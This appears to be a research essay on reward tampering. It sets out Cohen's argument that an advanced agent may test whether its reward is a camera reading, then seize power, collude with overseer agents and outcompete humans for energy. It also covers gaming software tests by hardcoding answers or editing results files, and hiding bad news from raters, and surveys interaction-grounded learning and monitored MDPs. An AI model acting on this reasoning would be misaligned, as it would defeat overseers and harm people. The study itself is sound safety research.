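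Suppose that honest work, which keeps the number on the box high, earns 0.8 per step under both models. Covering the lens with a paper that has a 1 on it earns 1.0 per step if μ-prox is true, but only 0.5 if μ-dist is true, because the number on the box falls while the agent neglects its work. The agent gives μ-prox a weight of *p* and μ-dist a weight of 1 − *p*, and it has *n* steps left. Without a test, it works honestly throughout and earns 0.8*n*.

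If the agent spends one step on the test, it learns which model is true and does whatever is best for the other *n* − 1 steps. This brings a total of 1 + (*n* − 1) = *n* if μ-prox is true, and 0.5 + 0.8(*n* − 1) = 0.8*n* − 0.3 if μ-dist is true. The expected gain from testing is therefore

$$p\,n+(1-p)(0.8n-0.3)-0.8n\;=\;0.2\,p\,n-0.3\,(1-p)$$

The agent stands to gain 0.2 on every step if μ-prox is true, and to lose 0.3 once if it is not. Testing pays when

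$$n>1.5\times\frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Weight on μ-prox | Testing pays if more than this many steps remain | Time this takes at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.5 | 14 seconds |
| 0.001 | about 1,500 | 25 minutes |
| One in a billion | about 1.5 billion | 48 years |

Cohen gives the example of an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about the next five rewards. Such an agent shouldn't test. With the payoffs used here, an agent with five steps left should test only if it gives μ-prox a weight above 0.23. But an agent that takes a thousand steps a second takes 1.5 billion steps in about 17 days. If it plans far ahead, even a hypothesis it considers a billion times less likely than the other may be worth testing.

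Under Assumption 2, the agent acts on these calculations, either because somebody designed it to or because training happened to produce a policy that does. Luca, the other host, asks whether this is a separate assumption or follows from the agent's competence. Cohen thinks it is worth stating because he has designed an agent for which it fails. That agent considers a range of models that fit its past fairly well, and judges each plan by the model under which that plan does worst. For the paper test, the worst case is μ-dist, under which the agent earns 0.8*n* − 0.3 if it tests and 0.8*n* if it doesn't. As long as μ-dist is among the models it considers, the agent leaves the camera alone however many steps remain. But Cohen designed it deliberately to behave this way, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan rationally.

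### How strongly a prior can favour the box

Assumption 3 concerns the size of *p*. The agent only has to give μ-prox enough weight to make a test worthwhile, even if it doesn't favour μ-prox.

If an agent's prior halves with every extra bit of program length, as AIXI's does, these weights correspond to differences in length. If the program for μ-prox is 10 bits longer than the one for μ-dist, μ-prox starts with about a thousandth of μ-dist's weight. If it is 30 bits longer, μ-prox starts with about a billionth. Each further bit doubles the number of steps that must remain for a test to be worthwhile. At 55 bits, an agent would have no reason to test even if it took a thousand steps a second and planned a million years ahead.

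Cohen thinks that a chess-playing agent would violate Assumption 3. Its distal model is that it gets reward when it wins at chess. Its proximal model has to include that it is on Earth, that a computer there is simulating a chess game, and that reward comes when this computer evaluates the game as a win. An agent that has seen only chess positions can predict them all without this extra description, which makes the program longer without improving any prediction. Nobody has measured the difference in bits, but 55 bits is very little room to describe a planet and a computer, since seven characters of ordinary text take up 56.

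This agent would assume the distal model without testing it. Even if it questioned the model, it could only move chess pieces. The closest thing to an experiment that Cohen suggests is a series of pawn moves that sends a message to the people watching. If the agent's moves ever made the computer's verdict differ from the actual result of the game, it would learn from the difference.

Some people would instead say that the agent has no beliefs about reward and just wants to win at chess. Cohen considers this a description of the same thing. He prefers to talk about beliefs because it makes clear how enormous a bias this outcome requires, which helps designers work out how to produce that bias or notice that their system lacks it.

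The difference in program length shrinks if the agent has to understand cameras and computers for its work. Its programs for μ-dist and μ-prox then share one long description of the room, the box, the camera and the wiring, and each needs only one more line to state which quantity is the reward. If the shared description contains a thousand quantities, picking out any one of them takes about 10 bits, whether it is the number on the box or the number in the image. Cohen thinks such an agent therefore needs little extra program length to represent μ-prox. Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on the job, the environment and how the designers deliver reward.

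Designers might try to build in a strong preference for μ-dist. Cohen warns that an agent will be less capable if it is certain about hypotheses its experience can't distinguish. In his example, a video game agent has always found a star on the right-hand side. When the star moves to the left, an open-minded agent acts on whichever explanation of its past rewards seems more likely, then tries another if no reward comes. An agent that was sure it had to go right would keep going right. This is a good reason to expect advanced agents to be open-minded in general, but an agent could still be open-minded about everything except whether its reward depends on what its camera sees.

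Even a strong prior protects the reward channel only if it favours something beyond the agent's sensors. Cohen imagines a chatbot that is certain that its reward consists in hearing phrases such as "perfect, that's great". It hears them through a microphone but may have no strong prior about what could cause the microphone to pick them up, so it could either please the person it is talking to or interfere with the microphone. Designers could also try to make μ-prox more complicated, for instance by adding a button that voids a reward. Cohen would like other researchers to investigate whether such methods are reasonable.

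### The cost of the experiment

Cohen considers Assumption 4 very likely because a brilliant agent can usually come up with a cheap experiment. The test in the calculation was quite expensive, since it cost the agent 0.3 if μ-dist was true. If the cost is *k* instead, the condition becomes

$$n>\frac{k}{0.2}\times\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose the agent can put the same paper in front of the lens without interrupting its work, so it loses only 0.003 if μ-dist is true. With a weight of 0.001 on μ-prox, the test is now worth running if at least about 15 steps remain, instead of 1,500. An agent that designs experiments well can therefore make up for a prior strongly against μ-prox.

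Myopia makes an agent less likely to test. A myopic agent gives weight only to its next few rewards, or discounts later ones steeply, so a single step spent on a test takes up a large share of the total it maximizes. In an endless run with discount factor γ, the same algebra holds with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), in place of *n*. If *p* is 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.9 doesn't test, because its effective horizon of 10 steps is below the threshold of 13.5. An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, so it tests.

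Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour's rewards would try to take over the world. But if a clock signals the end of the hour, the agent might be able to break the clock and go on collecting reward. In that case, Cohen says, designers deciding how far ahead an agent can safely plan should consider how long it would need to break the clock, not how long it would need to take over the world.

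The calculation has so far left out the people who run the agent. If they see it cover its own camera, they may switch it off, and then the test costs it all its future reward. Let *s* be the probability of this, and let the horizon be long enough that the test step itself hardly matters. The agent then gains 0.2 − *s* per remaining step on average if μ-prox is true, and loses 0.8*s* per step if μ-dist is true. Testing pays only if

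$$p\,(0.2-s)>(1-p)\times0.8\,s,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s<\frac{0.2\,p}{0.8+0.2\,p}$$

When *p* is 0.1, the limit is about 1 in 41. If the chance of being switched off is greater than that, no horizon is long enough to make this test worthwhile. When *p* is 0.001, a chance of 1 in 4,000 is enough to deter the agent.

Close supervision can therefore substitute for a strong prior, but only against tests that people would recognise. A leaf blowing across the lens gives the agent the same information, and nobody would blame the agent for it. The Conversation article therefore claims only that a rational agent should test the two possibilities if it can do so without risking much reward.

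Assumption 4 also fails if the agent has no experiment to run. An agent that knows it no longer receives rewards would learn nothing by covering the lens, so it could only weigh the two models against each other. With the payoffs used here, covering the lens is better than honest work only if 0.5 + 0.5*p* > 0.8, that is, if *p* > 0.6. However, a capable agent might avoid the choice by covering the lens while keeping the box high.

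### From a sheet of paper to a fortress

Once the agent has given up μ-dist, its best plan is to keep the camera's number at 1 for as long as possible. A sheet of paper works only until somebody removes it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already described the resulting incentive for an agent to gain arbitrary power in order to intervene in how its reward is provided.

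Assumption 5 is that the agent can gain such power. Cohen argues that if an agent has a rich enough set of actions, some scheme for taking over the world probably exists, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find it. He doesn't describe one. When Fin points out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agrees that it is very hard.

Designers could make Assumption 5 fail by restricting what the agent can do. Cohen proposes sealing the agent in an enclosure with a human operator, who reads the text it produces and gives it rewards. The agent would maximize only the rewards that arrive before the operator leaves, and the session would end early if information might leak out. The agent might still manipulate the operator into rewarding answers that merely sound true. Cohen calls this bad but not a disaster, because the agent has no incentive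 to influence what happens after the operator leaves. The enclosure also limits the agent's usefulness, since everyone else benefits only from what the operator has understood.

Fin doubts that an agent without such restrictions would need the whole world, since it could seal off its surroundings, show the camera pieces of paper and keep people from interfering. Cohen asks what would happen if a comet came. People intuitively feel that using a lot of energy is bad, but he sees no clear way to build this into an agent that only maximises reward. If the agent can raise its probability of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it will do so, because even that small increase is worth about eleven months of maximal reward in expectation. The Conversation also lists cosmic rays and meddling humans as dangers to the camera, and concludes that the agent would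 compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

The reasoning doesn't fully support that conclusion. More energy may always allow for a better defence, but a new defence also carries risks. Cohen himself observes that an agent almost certain of maximal reward for ever should become wary of doing anything unprecedented. He uses this to explain why it wouldn't take its own computer apart, but a planetary comet shield would be unprecedented too. The agent might stop expanding once its next project looked more dangerous than the comet, though by then it could already have taken more than people can spare.

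Fin also thinks it would be easier for the agent to change a line of its own code than to build a comet shield. Cohen replies that an agent that believes μ-prox judges every action by its effect on the number the camera records, and changing the code does not affect that number. Even if the agent believed its reward came from a nearer link, such as a memory cell, it would still have to stop people from shutting down the computer the next day.

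Luca proposes a more hopeful kind of self-modification, in which the agent repairs itself so that it again believes the box determines its reward. Cohen doesn't expect an agent to consider this a good plan, because it would be discarding a hypothesis that its observations have given it no reason to reject. If that hypothesis was right, the repaired agent could miss out on all the reward.

Cohen doubts that less advanced agents would give some warning by doing smaller kinds of damage. If an agent cannot take over the world, people will switch it off when it does anything that looks bad, so such behaviour would be a poor way to get reward over the long term. If he is right, good behaviour from an agent that cannot yet take over is weak evidence that it believes μ-dist.

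### Contests with people and other agents

People would want some of the world's energy to grow food, so an agent that tried to take all of it would have to defeat them. Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably succeed. This is nearly true by definition, and the real uncertainty is whether and when anybody will build such an agent. Cohen thinks it is plausible, but not particularly likely, that this will take another 80 years.

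Fin asks whether several capable agents might keep one another in check. Cohen first considers people using agents somewhat more advanced than themselves to oversee a much more advanced one. If Assumptions 1 to 4 also hold for the overseers, each would take control of its own reward if it could. The most advanced agent can offer to create a helper that takes over the world and secures maximal reward for all the agents forever, if the overseers stay out of the way. Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. He also expects two equally matched agents to cooperate, since one comet shield would protect both their reward channels.

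The offer would not tempt every overseer. A myopic one would gain little from reward in the distant future, and one convinced of its own distal model would want to get its task done rather than secure its sensors. To accept, an overseer would also have to believe that the other agent would keep its promise after the takeover. Cohen's objection is therefore strongest against schemes in which the overseers are weaker agents of the same design.

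Fin then suggests giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen considers this very unstable. He compares it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the three-point line while everyone hopes the balls collide above the basket every time. As soon as one player slips or pulls a muscle, the other scores. Cohen admits that he has this picture "without real justification", but he supports it with a more specific case. If two rival agents affect the world mainly by showing text to people, and one convinces a person that the other is out to get them, the distrusted agent loses most of its influence.

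### What the proximal model adds

Luca wonders whether the distinction between the two models matters as much as it seems to. Even an agent certain of μ-dist would lose reward if somebody interfered with its plans, so the danger might come from the possibility of interference and not from the camera.

Cohen accepts that an agent convinced of μ-dist might seek power to make sure everything goes well. This does no harm in the magic-box example, because the number on the box measures how good the world is, so an agent that tries to raise it is trying to make the world better. But an agent convinced of μ-prox has no further use for a good world once it has secured the camera's number.

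This answer relies on a box that cannot be wrong. Cohen gives a more realistic example, in which a person types into a computer how satisfied they are. If the agent believes its reward depends on the person's satisfaction, it has a reason not to take over the world, since the person might not be satisfied with that. If it believes its reward depends on what the computer receives, the person's objections matter to it only to the extent that they get in its way. The distal model is still not completely safe, because an agent that holds it could keep the person satisfied by hiding bad news from them, and the ratings would give it no reason to stop.

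## Arbitrary reward protocols and unknown reward codes

Instead of the magic box, designers can use other reward protocols, such as scores typed in by a person or automatic tests of software the agent has written. Each of these protocols produces rival models of the goal, just as the box does. The agent may also not have been told which of its signals mean success and which mean failure. Researchers have designed several kinds of learning program for this situation, all of which rely on assumptions about how the signal arises.

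### A protocol as a chain of maps

One can write a protocol as a series of maps, each of which turns one thing into another. If *x*₀ is the state of the world at some step, then a protocol with four maps is

$$x_0\xrightarrow{\;f_1\;}x_1\xrightarrow{\;f_2\;}x_2\xrightarrow{\;f_3\;}x_3\xrightarrow{\;f_4\;}x_4=r$$

Here *f*₁ is the judgement of how good the state is, and *f*₂ encodes that judgement as digits on a screen. The sensor reading *f*₃ turns the screen into pixels, and *f*₄ turns the pixels into the number the computer stores as the reward *r*.

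Each result in the chain provides a model of the goal. In a protocol with *n* maps, the model for result *x*ₖ is

$$r=g_k(x_k),\qquad g_k=f_n\circ\cdots\circ f_{k+1}$$

where ∘ means that the map on its right applies first. For the last result, *g* changes nothing. There are therefore *n* + 1 models, and Cohen's distal and proximal models are two of them. Since a result may be an image or a spoken word instead of a number, each model has to specify both a place in the chain and a code for reading off the reward at that place.

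All these models predict the same rewards while the equipment works. If something replaces *x*ᵢ with a different value and this changes the stored number, the models for *x*ᵢ and everything after it predict the new number. The models for everything before *x*ᵢ still predict the old number, so their predictions are wrong.

| Event | Result replaced | Models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone flatters the judge into a higher verdict | *x*₁ | *x*₀ |
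| The screen shows the wrong digits | *x*₂ | *x*₀ and *x*₁ |
| Paper covers the lens | *x*₃ | *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
| A fault overwrites the memory cell | *x*₄ | *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ |

Any fault that changes the reward is evidence against models that place the reward at the far end of the chain, but not against the model that places it at the near end.

A prior that favours short programs can work in the other direction. The digit-reading program undoes what the screen did, so the maps from *f*₂ to *f*₄ cancel out and a model of *x*₁ can omit them. A model of *x*₃ has to include how digits become pixels and how pixels become digits again. But an agent that needs to understand screens and cameras for its work already has most of that description. Designers who want the prior to favour *x*₁ would therefore need equipment that takes a long program to describe and that the agent has no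 other reason to understand.

### Typed scores, software tests and learned reward models

Three common protocols show how the readings differ in practice.

| Protocol | Distal reading | Intermediate reading | Proximal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types scores | How satisfied the person is | The score the person types | The number the computer receives |
| Automated software tests | Whether the program does what its users need | Whether the program passes the tests as written | What the results file reports |
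| A learned reward model | Which answer people would prefer | The score the model gives the answer | The number the training program stores |

With typed scores, the agent can raise the intermediate quantity without tampering with the computer. It could beg for a good mark or make the person afraid to give a bad one, which would raise the typed score but leave the person less satisfied.

Suppose the agent has to write a function that squares a number, and the tests check that 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9. A program that returns 4 for 2, 9 for 3 and 0 for everything else passes both tests but is useless, so it separates the distal reading from the intermediate one. If the agent can edit the results file, it can separate the intermediate reading from the proximal one by writing "passed" next to a test that failed. These experiments take a software agent almost no effort, whereas a robot has to find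 paper and put it in front of a lens.

A learned reward model is a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use its scores in place of human ratings. Nobody judges the agent's new answer, so the distal reading refers to a judgement that never takes place. The network will also give some answers the wrong score, perhaps by overrating long ones if the raters tended to like them. Each such mistake is evidence against the distal reading, provided the agent can tell in some other way that people would have disliked the answer.

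Cohen's box never makes mistakes, so the models' predictions can't differ until his agent interferes with something or an accident happens. In the three protocols above, ordinary errors of judgement may make the predictions differ without any interference.

### A button that voids rewards

In the Hear This Idea interview, Luca suggests using such errors to teach the agent the right model. The designers would put a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that the resulting rewards were not its real rewards. Cohen points out that they would need some way to tell it. He imagines them pressing a button that sends a signal to the agent's computer whenever a reward is wrong.

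The distal model doesn't have to change, because reward still equals the number on the box whenever the agent receives a reward. The proximal model can account for the button by adding the condition that reward equals the number the camera captures only when nobody is pressing the button. While somebody is pressing it, the model can predict any reward, because the agent receives none that could contradict the prediction.

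If any prediction is allowed on voided steps, then the original proximal model, on which reward always equals the number in the image, is allowed too. Under that model, the voided 0.90 was a real reward that the agent didn't see. The button adds to the model's length only if the designers also tell the agent that the reward was *not* 0.90. In that case, Cohen suggests, a simple proximal model could set the reward to 0 when somebody presses the button and to the camera's number otherwise. It could equally set the reward to 1 for a press. An agent that believed the first version would want to keep people away from the button, and one that believed the second would want to hold it down.

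Fin remarks that a button is unlikely to stop an agent that can take over the world. Cohen replies that the button is meant to obscure how reward arrives, not to make interference harder. It makes the proximal model slightly longer without lengthening the distal model. He suggests that enough "moves like this" might make the difference so large that the agent never considers the proximal model.

A rough calculation shows why the idea is tempting. Picking out the button from a thousand quantities in the agent's world-model takes about 10 bits, and stating what happens when somebody presses it might take another 5. Four unrelated exceptions of this length would add 60 bits. With the payoffs used earlier, 55 bits are enough to leave even an agent that plans a million years ahead with no reason to cover its camera.

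But the exceptions have to be unrelated, because if the agent can summarise all four as "unless somebody cancels the reward", it needs only one clause. The designers also have to catch nearly every error. In the earlier example of a display hypothesis that allows for faults, a single reward that matched the camera and not the box reduced that hypothesis's odds by a factor of 9,900, or about 13 bits. Five errors that nobody voided would count 66 bits against the distal model, more than it gained from the four exceptions.

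The model that places reward at the end of the chain is also hard to lengthen. In the notation above, a button adds another map, which takes the stored number and the button's state and passes on only the rewards that count. A model that defines reward as this last map's output needs no exceptions, however intricate the earlier equipment is. To lengthen this model, designers would have to keep the agent from learning that it runs on a computer with such a map. That may be possible for an agent that only plays chess, but an intricate protocol full of people and buttons gives an agent in the real world more reason to study how its rewards arrive.

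Protocol complexity is still an unproven proposal. To test it convincingly, researchers would have to show how many bits a given protocol adds to each model for a particular agent, and that number depends on what else the agent has learned.

### Learning from feedback that nobody has labelled

So far the agent has known which number to maximise and has been unsure only about what causes it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that receives no such number. Its examples include a smart speaker that must learn how its owner expresses pleasure or annoyance, and a prosthetic arm that must adapt to its user's control signals.

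At each step the learner sees a context *x*, chooses one of *K* actions and receives feedback *y*, which may be an image, a sound or a list of measurements. The feedback carries information about a hidden reward *r*, which is either 0 or 1. The learner searches jointly for a policy π and a decoder ψ that turns each piece of feedback into a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of *r*.

A learner that only looks for the policy and decoder with the highest decoded reward can fail in two ways. A decoder that turns all feedback into 1 gives every policy a perfect score, and a decoder that has the code backwards reads negative feedback as positive. Xie and colleagues solve the first problem by comparing the policy with one they know to be bad, usually one that chooses actions at random.

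They solve the rest with an independence assumption. Once the hidden reward is fixed, the feedback must not depend any further on the context or the action. The owner of the speaker may groan in an unusual way, for instance, but has to groan in the same way at a bad song and at a wrong weather report. Let *V*(π) be the average hidden reward under policy π, and let *V*(π, ψ) be the average decoded reward. The assumption then gives

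$$V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi)=\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi$$

where Δψ is the decoder's average output when the hidden reward is 1, minus its average output when the hidden reward is 0. The learner can estimate the left-hand side from its own experience. For any decoder with a positive Δψ, a policy with a higher hidden reward also scores higher on the left-hand side.

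But the right-hand side is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens if the learner pairs a reversed decoder with the worst policy. To exclude this pair, Xie and colleagues assume that random actions usually fail. The table shows why this assumption helps in tasks where the best policy always succeeds, the worst always fails, and a perfect decoder is available.

| Task | Random success rate | Score of the best policy with the right decoder | Score of the worst policy with the reversed decoder |
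|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actions, one right | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | −0.1 × −1 = 0.1 |
| Two actions, one right | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | −0.5 × −1 = 0.5 |
| Ten actions, nine right | 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | −0.9 × −1 = 0.9 |

In the first task, the learner picks the correct pair. With only two actions it cannot choose between the pairs, and in the third task it would learn to fail every time. The rarity of success distinguishes good from bad, and the learner's designers have to know that success is rare.

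Xie and colleagues' algorithm, E2G, explores by taking a random action. It adds the context, action and feedback to its records, then searches for the policy and decoder with the greatest advantage over random choice in those records. Because a random action matches the policy's choice once in *K* times on average, the algorithm multiplies the decoded reward by *K* in the cases that match. It then follows the best policy for a while before exploring again. At first it only explores, because with few records the reversed pair might look better by chance.

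Xie and colleagues tested the approach on images of handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and guessed which it was. As feedback, it received an image of a handwritten one if the guess was right and a handwritten zero if it was wrong, but it was not told that a one meant a correct guess. They gave the learner 60,000 examples, compared it with two learners that had better information, and averaged the results over 16 runs.

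| What the learner was told after each example | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct digit | 90.62% |
| Whether its guess was right | 85.58% |
| Nothing, but it saw an image of a one or a zero | 82.21% |

The last two results differ by less than their standard deviations, which were over four percentage points each. Having to work out the code therefore made little difference to the learner's performance, but the code was simple, and the task was designed to meet both assumptions.

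A program could also have solved this task by sorting the feedback images into two groups, without looking at its own actions. To show that this can fail, Xie and colleagues describe ten tasks, one for each digit. In the task for the digit 7, for example, a right guess produces an image of a 7 and a wrong guess produces an image of another digit, with the other nine equally likely. A learner that guesses at random is right a tenth of the time, so every digit appears in a tenth of the feedback in all ten tasks. The learner therefore can't tell from the feedback alone which digit means success. It can find out only by seeing which feedback follows which action in which context.

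The same setup can test whether the learner has found the goal or only its signal. Suppose the learner has an eleventh action, which holds a picture of a one in front of the camera that receives its feedback. With the right decoder, random choice among the eleven actions earns an average decoded reward of 2/11, or about 0.18. A policy that guesses correctly 82% of the time earns 0.64 more than random choice, while one that always holds up the picture earns 0.82 more, so the learner would choose the picture.

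If the hidden reward is a correct guess, the eleventh action, holding up a picture of a one, violates the independence assumption because it produces an image of a one without a correct guess. If the hidden reward is instead the appearance of a one in front of the camera, the feedback depends only on that reward, both assumptions hold, and holding up the picture is the right action. The learner's data are the same under either interpretation. It has correctly learned that a one is favorable feedback, but not whether the goal is the one itself or the correct guess it reports.

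### Users who signal in different ways

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) later loosened the independence assumption by allowing the feedback to depend on the action as well as the hidden reward, as long as it doesn't depend on the context once both are fixed. Under this weaker assumption, the feedback after the eleventh action can always be a one even though the hidden reward is 0. The assumption also allows the other interpretation, in which the one itself is the reward.

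*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to multi-step tasks, such as conversations in which a program asks a question before making a booking. The hidden reward comes only at the end, and the same feedback may mean different things from different users.

The decoder learns to predict the learner's last action from the feedback, while the learner chooses that action at random. In the simulated task, one of five actions earns the reward with probability 0.9 and each of the other four with probability 0.1. After good feedback, the probability that the learner took the best action is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 4 × 0.1), or about 0.69.

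| Hidden reward | Probability that the learner took the best action | Probability of each other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Good feedback points to one action, while bad feedback leaves four about equally likely, so the learner can recognise good feedback without knowing what it looks like. This again requires success to be rare, meaning that the actions' chances of reward must add up to less than half the number of actions. Zhang and colleagues write that an agent cannot learn the optimal policy without some way to break the symmetry between rewards of 0 and 1.

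In some final states, every action leads to the same expected reward, so the learner cannot infer that reward from feedback or decide whether the state is worth reaching. Zhang and colleagues require the designers to supply this value. For example, the designers might assign 0 to a conversation that ends with the program replying "I don't know" whatever it tries.

In the simulation, 70% of users sent feedback equal to the hidden reward and 30% sent the opposite. After 40,000 three-step episodes, the learner's average reward was about 0.7. The best possible policy earns 0.729, because its best action must succeed three times in a row, each time with probability 0.9. Zhang and colleagues built a second task from about 3,700 restaurant and film booking dialogues, and the average reward on it reached 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the wrong answers for this task, so they may have been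 easier to spot than real users' misunderstandings.

Zhang and colleagues also mention a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues for feedback in ordinary language. Its guarantees assume a reliable way to verify the signal. All of these methods need something outside the data to establish what counts as success.

### Interfaces without calibration

A brain-computer interface lets a person control a machine through measurements of their brain activity. It usually needs a calibration phase, in which the program trains on brain signals labeled with their meanings. Xie and colleagues point out that this training can be laborious and the interface may need recalibrating if the sensors move.

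Jonathan Grizou and colleagues proposed skipping this phase in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014). *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) presented the problem of building such systems as a demonstration in which people crack the code of a vault. The program starts with a list of tasks the person might have in mind. Each task implies which of the machine's actions the person would approve of, and so gives every recorded signal a label, "right" or "wrong". The program looks for the task whose labels divide the signals most cleanly into two kinds.

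Suppose a cursor moves along a row of five cells, and a person wants it to reach one of them. After each move, a program records the person's brain activity as one number. Nothing in the program specifies whether a high number means approval.

| Move | Signal | Label if the target is cell 4 | Label if the target is cell 5 | Label if the target is cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.8 | Right | Right | Wrong |
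| 4 to 5 | 0.2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 5 to 4 | 0.8 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4 to 3 | 0.2 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

If the target is cell 4, both high signals mean "right" and both low ones mean "wrong". With either of the other two targets, one high signal would mean "right" and the other "wrong". The program therefore infers that the target is cell 4 and learns the code at the same time. Real brain signals are noisy, so a program has to compare how well each target's labels fit the signals over many moves, without requiring the labels to separate high and low signals perfectly.

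The method fails when two tasks are mirror images, as in the two-action task above. Every move towards cell 5 is a move away from cell 1, so a person who wants cell 5 and uses high signals for approval produces the same record as one who wants cell 1 and uses low signals for approval. Both labellings divide the signals equally well, and more moves of the same kind will not show which is correct.

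Another action can break the symmetry. If the cursor pauses in cell 3, the pause is wrong whether the person wants cell 1 or cell 5, so the signal that follows must mean "wrong". This identifies the code, which the program can use to work out which cell the person wants. Unlike Xie and colleagues' learner, the program doesn't have to assume that most actions fail, but it needs an action that is right for all the remaining tasks or wrong for all of them.

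The program's answer depends heavily on its list of possible tasks. Suppose someone added the task "make the signal high". This task would label every high signal "right" and every low one "wrong", so its labels would always fit the signals perfectly. With noisy signals, they would fit better than the labels from the person's real task. This is the calibration-free counterpart of the hypothesis that reward is the number in the memory cell. The program avoids this answer only because its designers listed cells, and not signals, as possible tasks.

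*Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025) continues this line of research with a label-free method for ranking and recovering what a person has in mind. It cites the calibration-free work and Interaction-Grounded Learning.

### Rewards that exist when nobody reports them

The learners above have to decode a signal, but they receive one each time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose reward still exists when they can't observe it. Its example is a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody scolds it, but the spill is just as bad.

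They divide the robot's surroundings into an environment and a monitor, each with its own states, actions and rewards. The environment produces a reward *r*ᴱ at every step. The monitor determines what the agent sees of it, which Parisi and colleagues call the proxy reward:

$$\hat r^{E}_t\sim\mathcal M\big(r^{E}_t,\,s^{M}_t,\,a^{M}_t\big)$$

Here *s*ᴹ is the monitor's state, such as whether the owner is at home, and *a*ᴹ is the action by which the agent tries to influence the monitor, such as asking for a verdict. The proxy reward may be a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning the agent sees no reward. The agent's task is to maximise the discounted sum of *r*ᴱ and the monitor's own reward *r*ᴹ, without counting the proxy reward. The monitor's reward can penalise the agent for asking.

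Parisi and colleagues don't treat the owner's reaction as a delayed reward, because the water might dry before the owner returns, or the robot might learn to spill it only where the owner won't look. A robot that maximised reactions would have no reason to avoid either outcome. By definition, the framework places the goal at the far end of the reward chain.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent that has to reach the rightmost cell and can turn monitoring on along the way. The best policy is to go straight there with monitoring off, because the agent receives the reward even when it doesn't see it.

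Whether an agent can learn such a policy depends on what it observes. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent cannot tell apart from the true one, and unsolvable otherwise. In the worst case, which they call hopeless, every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits the evidence, as happens if the agent never sees a reward.

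For solvable problems, Parisi and colleagues proposed that the agent keep a table of estimated environment rewards and learn from the estimates when the real rewards are hidden. This method converges to an optimal policy if the agent has some chance of seeing the reward for every action in every state and can return to each state without limit. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning that any reward it shows is the real one.

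Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced the table with a neural network and tested it on a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room of 100 cells. The robot gets +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In the first experiment, it could monitor its reward at any step, with a penalty of 0.2 each time. The robot with the reward network soon stopped monitoring and came close to the best possible total. A second robot, which treated every unseen reward as zero, kept monitoring at every step. This makes sense because, with unseen rewards counted as zero, watering a dry plant was worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. A third robot, which learned only from the steps where it saw the reward, kept monitoring whenever it watered a plant.

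In the next experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. It could get no evidence about whether plants on the right also needed water, so the problem is unsolvable by the definition above. The robot watered them anyway, and its reward network was about as accurate on the right as on the left. The robot succeeded because the network treats similar-looking plants the same way. This tendency acted like a prior, favoring one reward function over others that fit the evidence equally well.

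The same tendency failed when the right half of the room also contained cacti, because watering a cactus carried a penalty of −1. The robot had never seen that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to predict similar rewards for familiar plants and different rewards for new ones. A cautious policy takes ten of these networks at a time and plans for the average of the five that predict the least reward, or for the single one that predicts the least. The original robot, which had one reward network, watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, compared with an average of 3.28 times for the ordinary plants on the left. The figure of four is uncertain (95% confidence interval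 0.81 to 8.02). The cautious policies watered the unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as the original robot did, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often.

Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, also deal with rewards that the agent can never see. They show that their agent converges to a minimax-optimal policy, which does as well as possible in the worst case the agent cannot rule out, and they bound how much experience it needs. This caution limits the damage from a wrong guess, but the agent still does not learn what the hidden reward is.

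These agents have no reason to prefer being watched or unwatched for its own sake. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's reward network takes only the environment's state and action as input, so the monitor's state cannot become part of the goal. The designers excluded the monitor's state when they decided what belongs to the environment and what belongs to the monitor, and the agent did not infer this from its history.

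The choice protects the goal only as long as the monitor is truthful. A camera that goes dark fits the framework, because the agent sees ⊥ and relies on its estimates. A camera pointed at a sheet of paper with 0.90 on it reports a false number, and the reward network trains on that number as if it were real. If the environment's state includes the sheet of paper, the network will learn to predict a reward of 0.90 for a room with paper in that position. An agent that maximised the network's estimates would then put the paper there, even though its designers defined its goal as the reward at the far end of the chain. Parisi and colleagues' framework allows for monitors that give false readings, but Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave them to future work.

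## Agents that are uncertain about their goal

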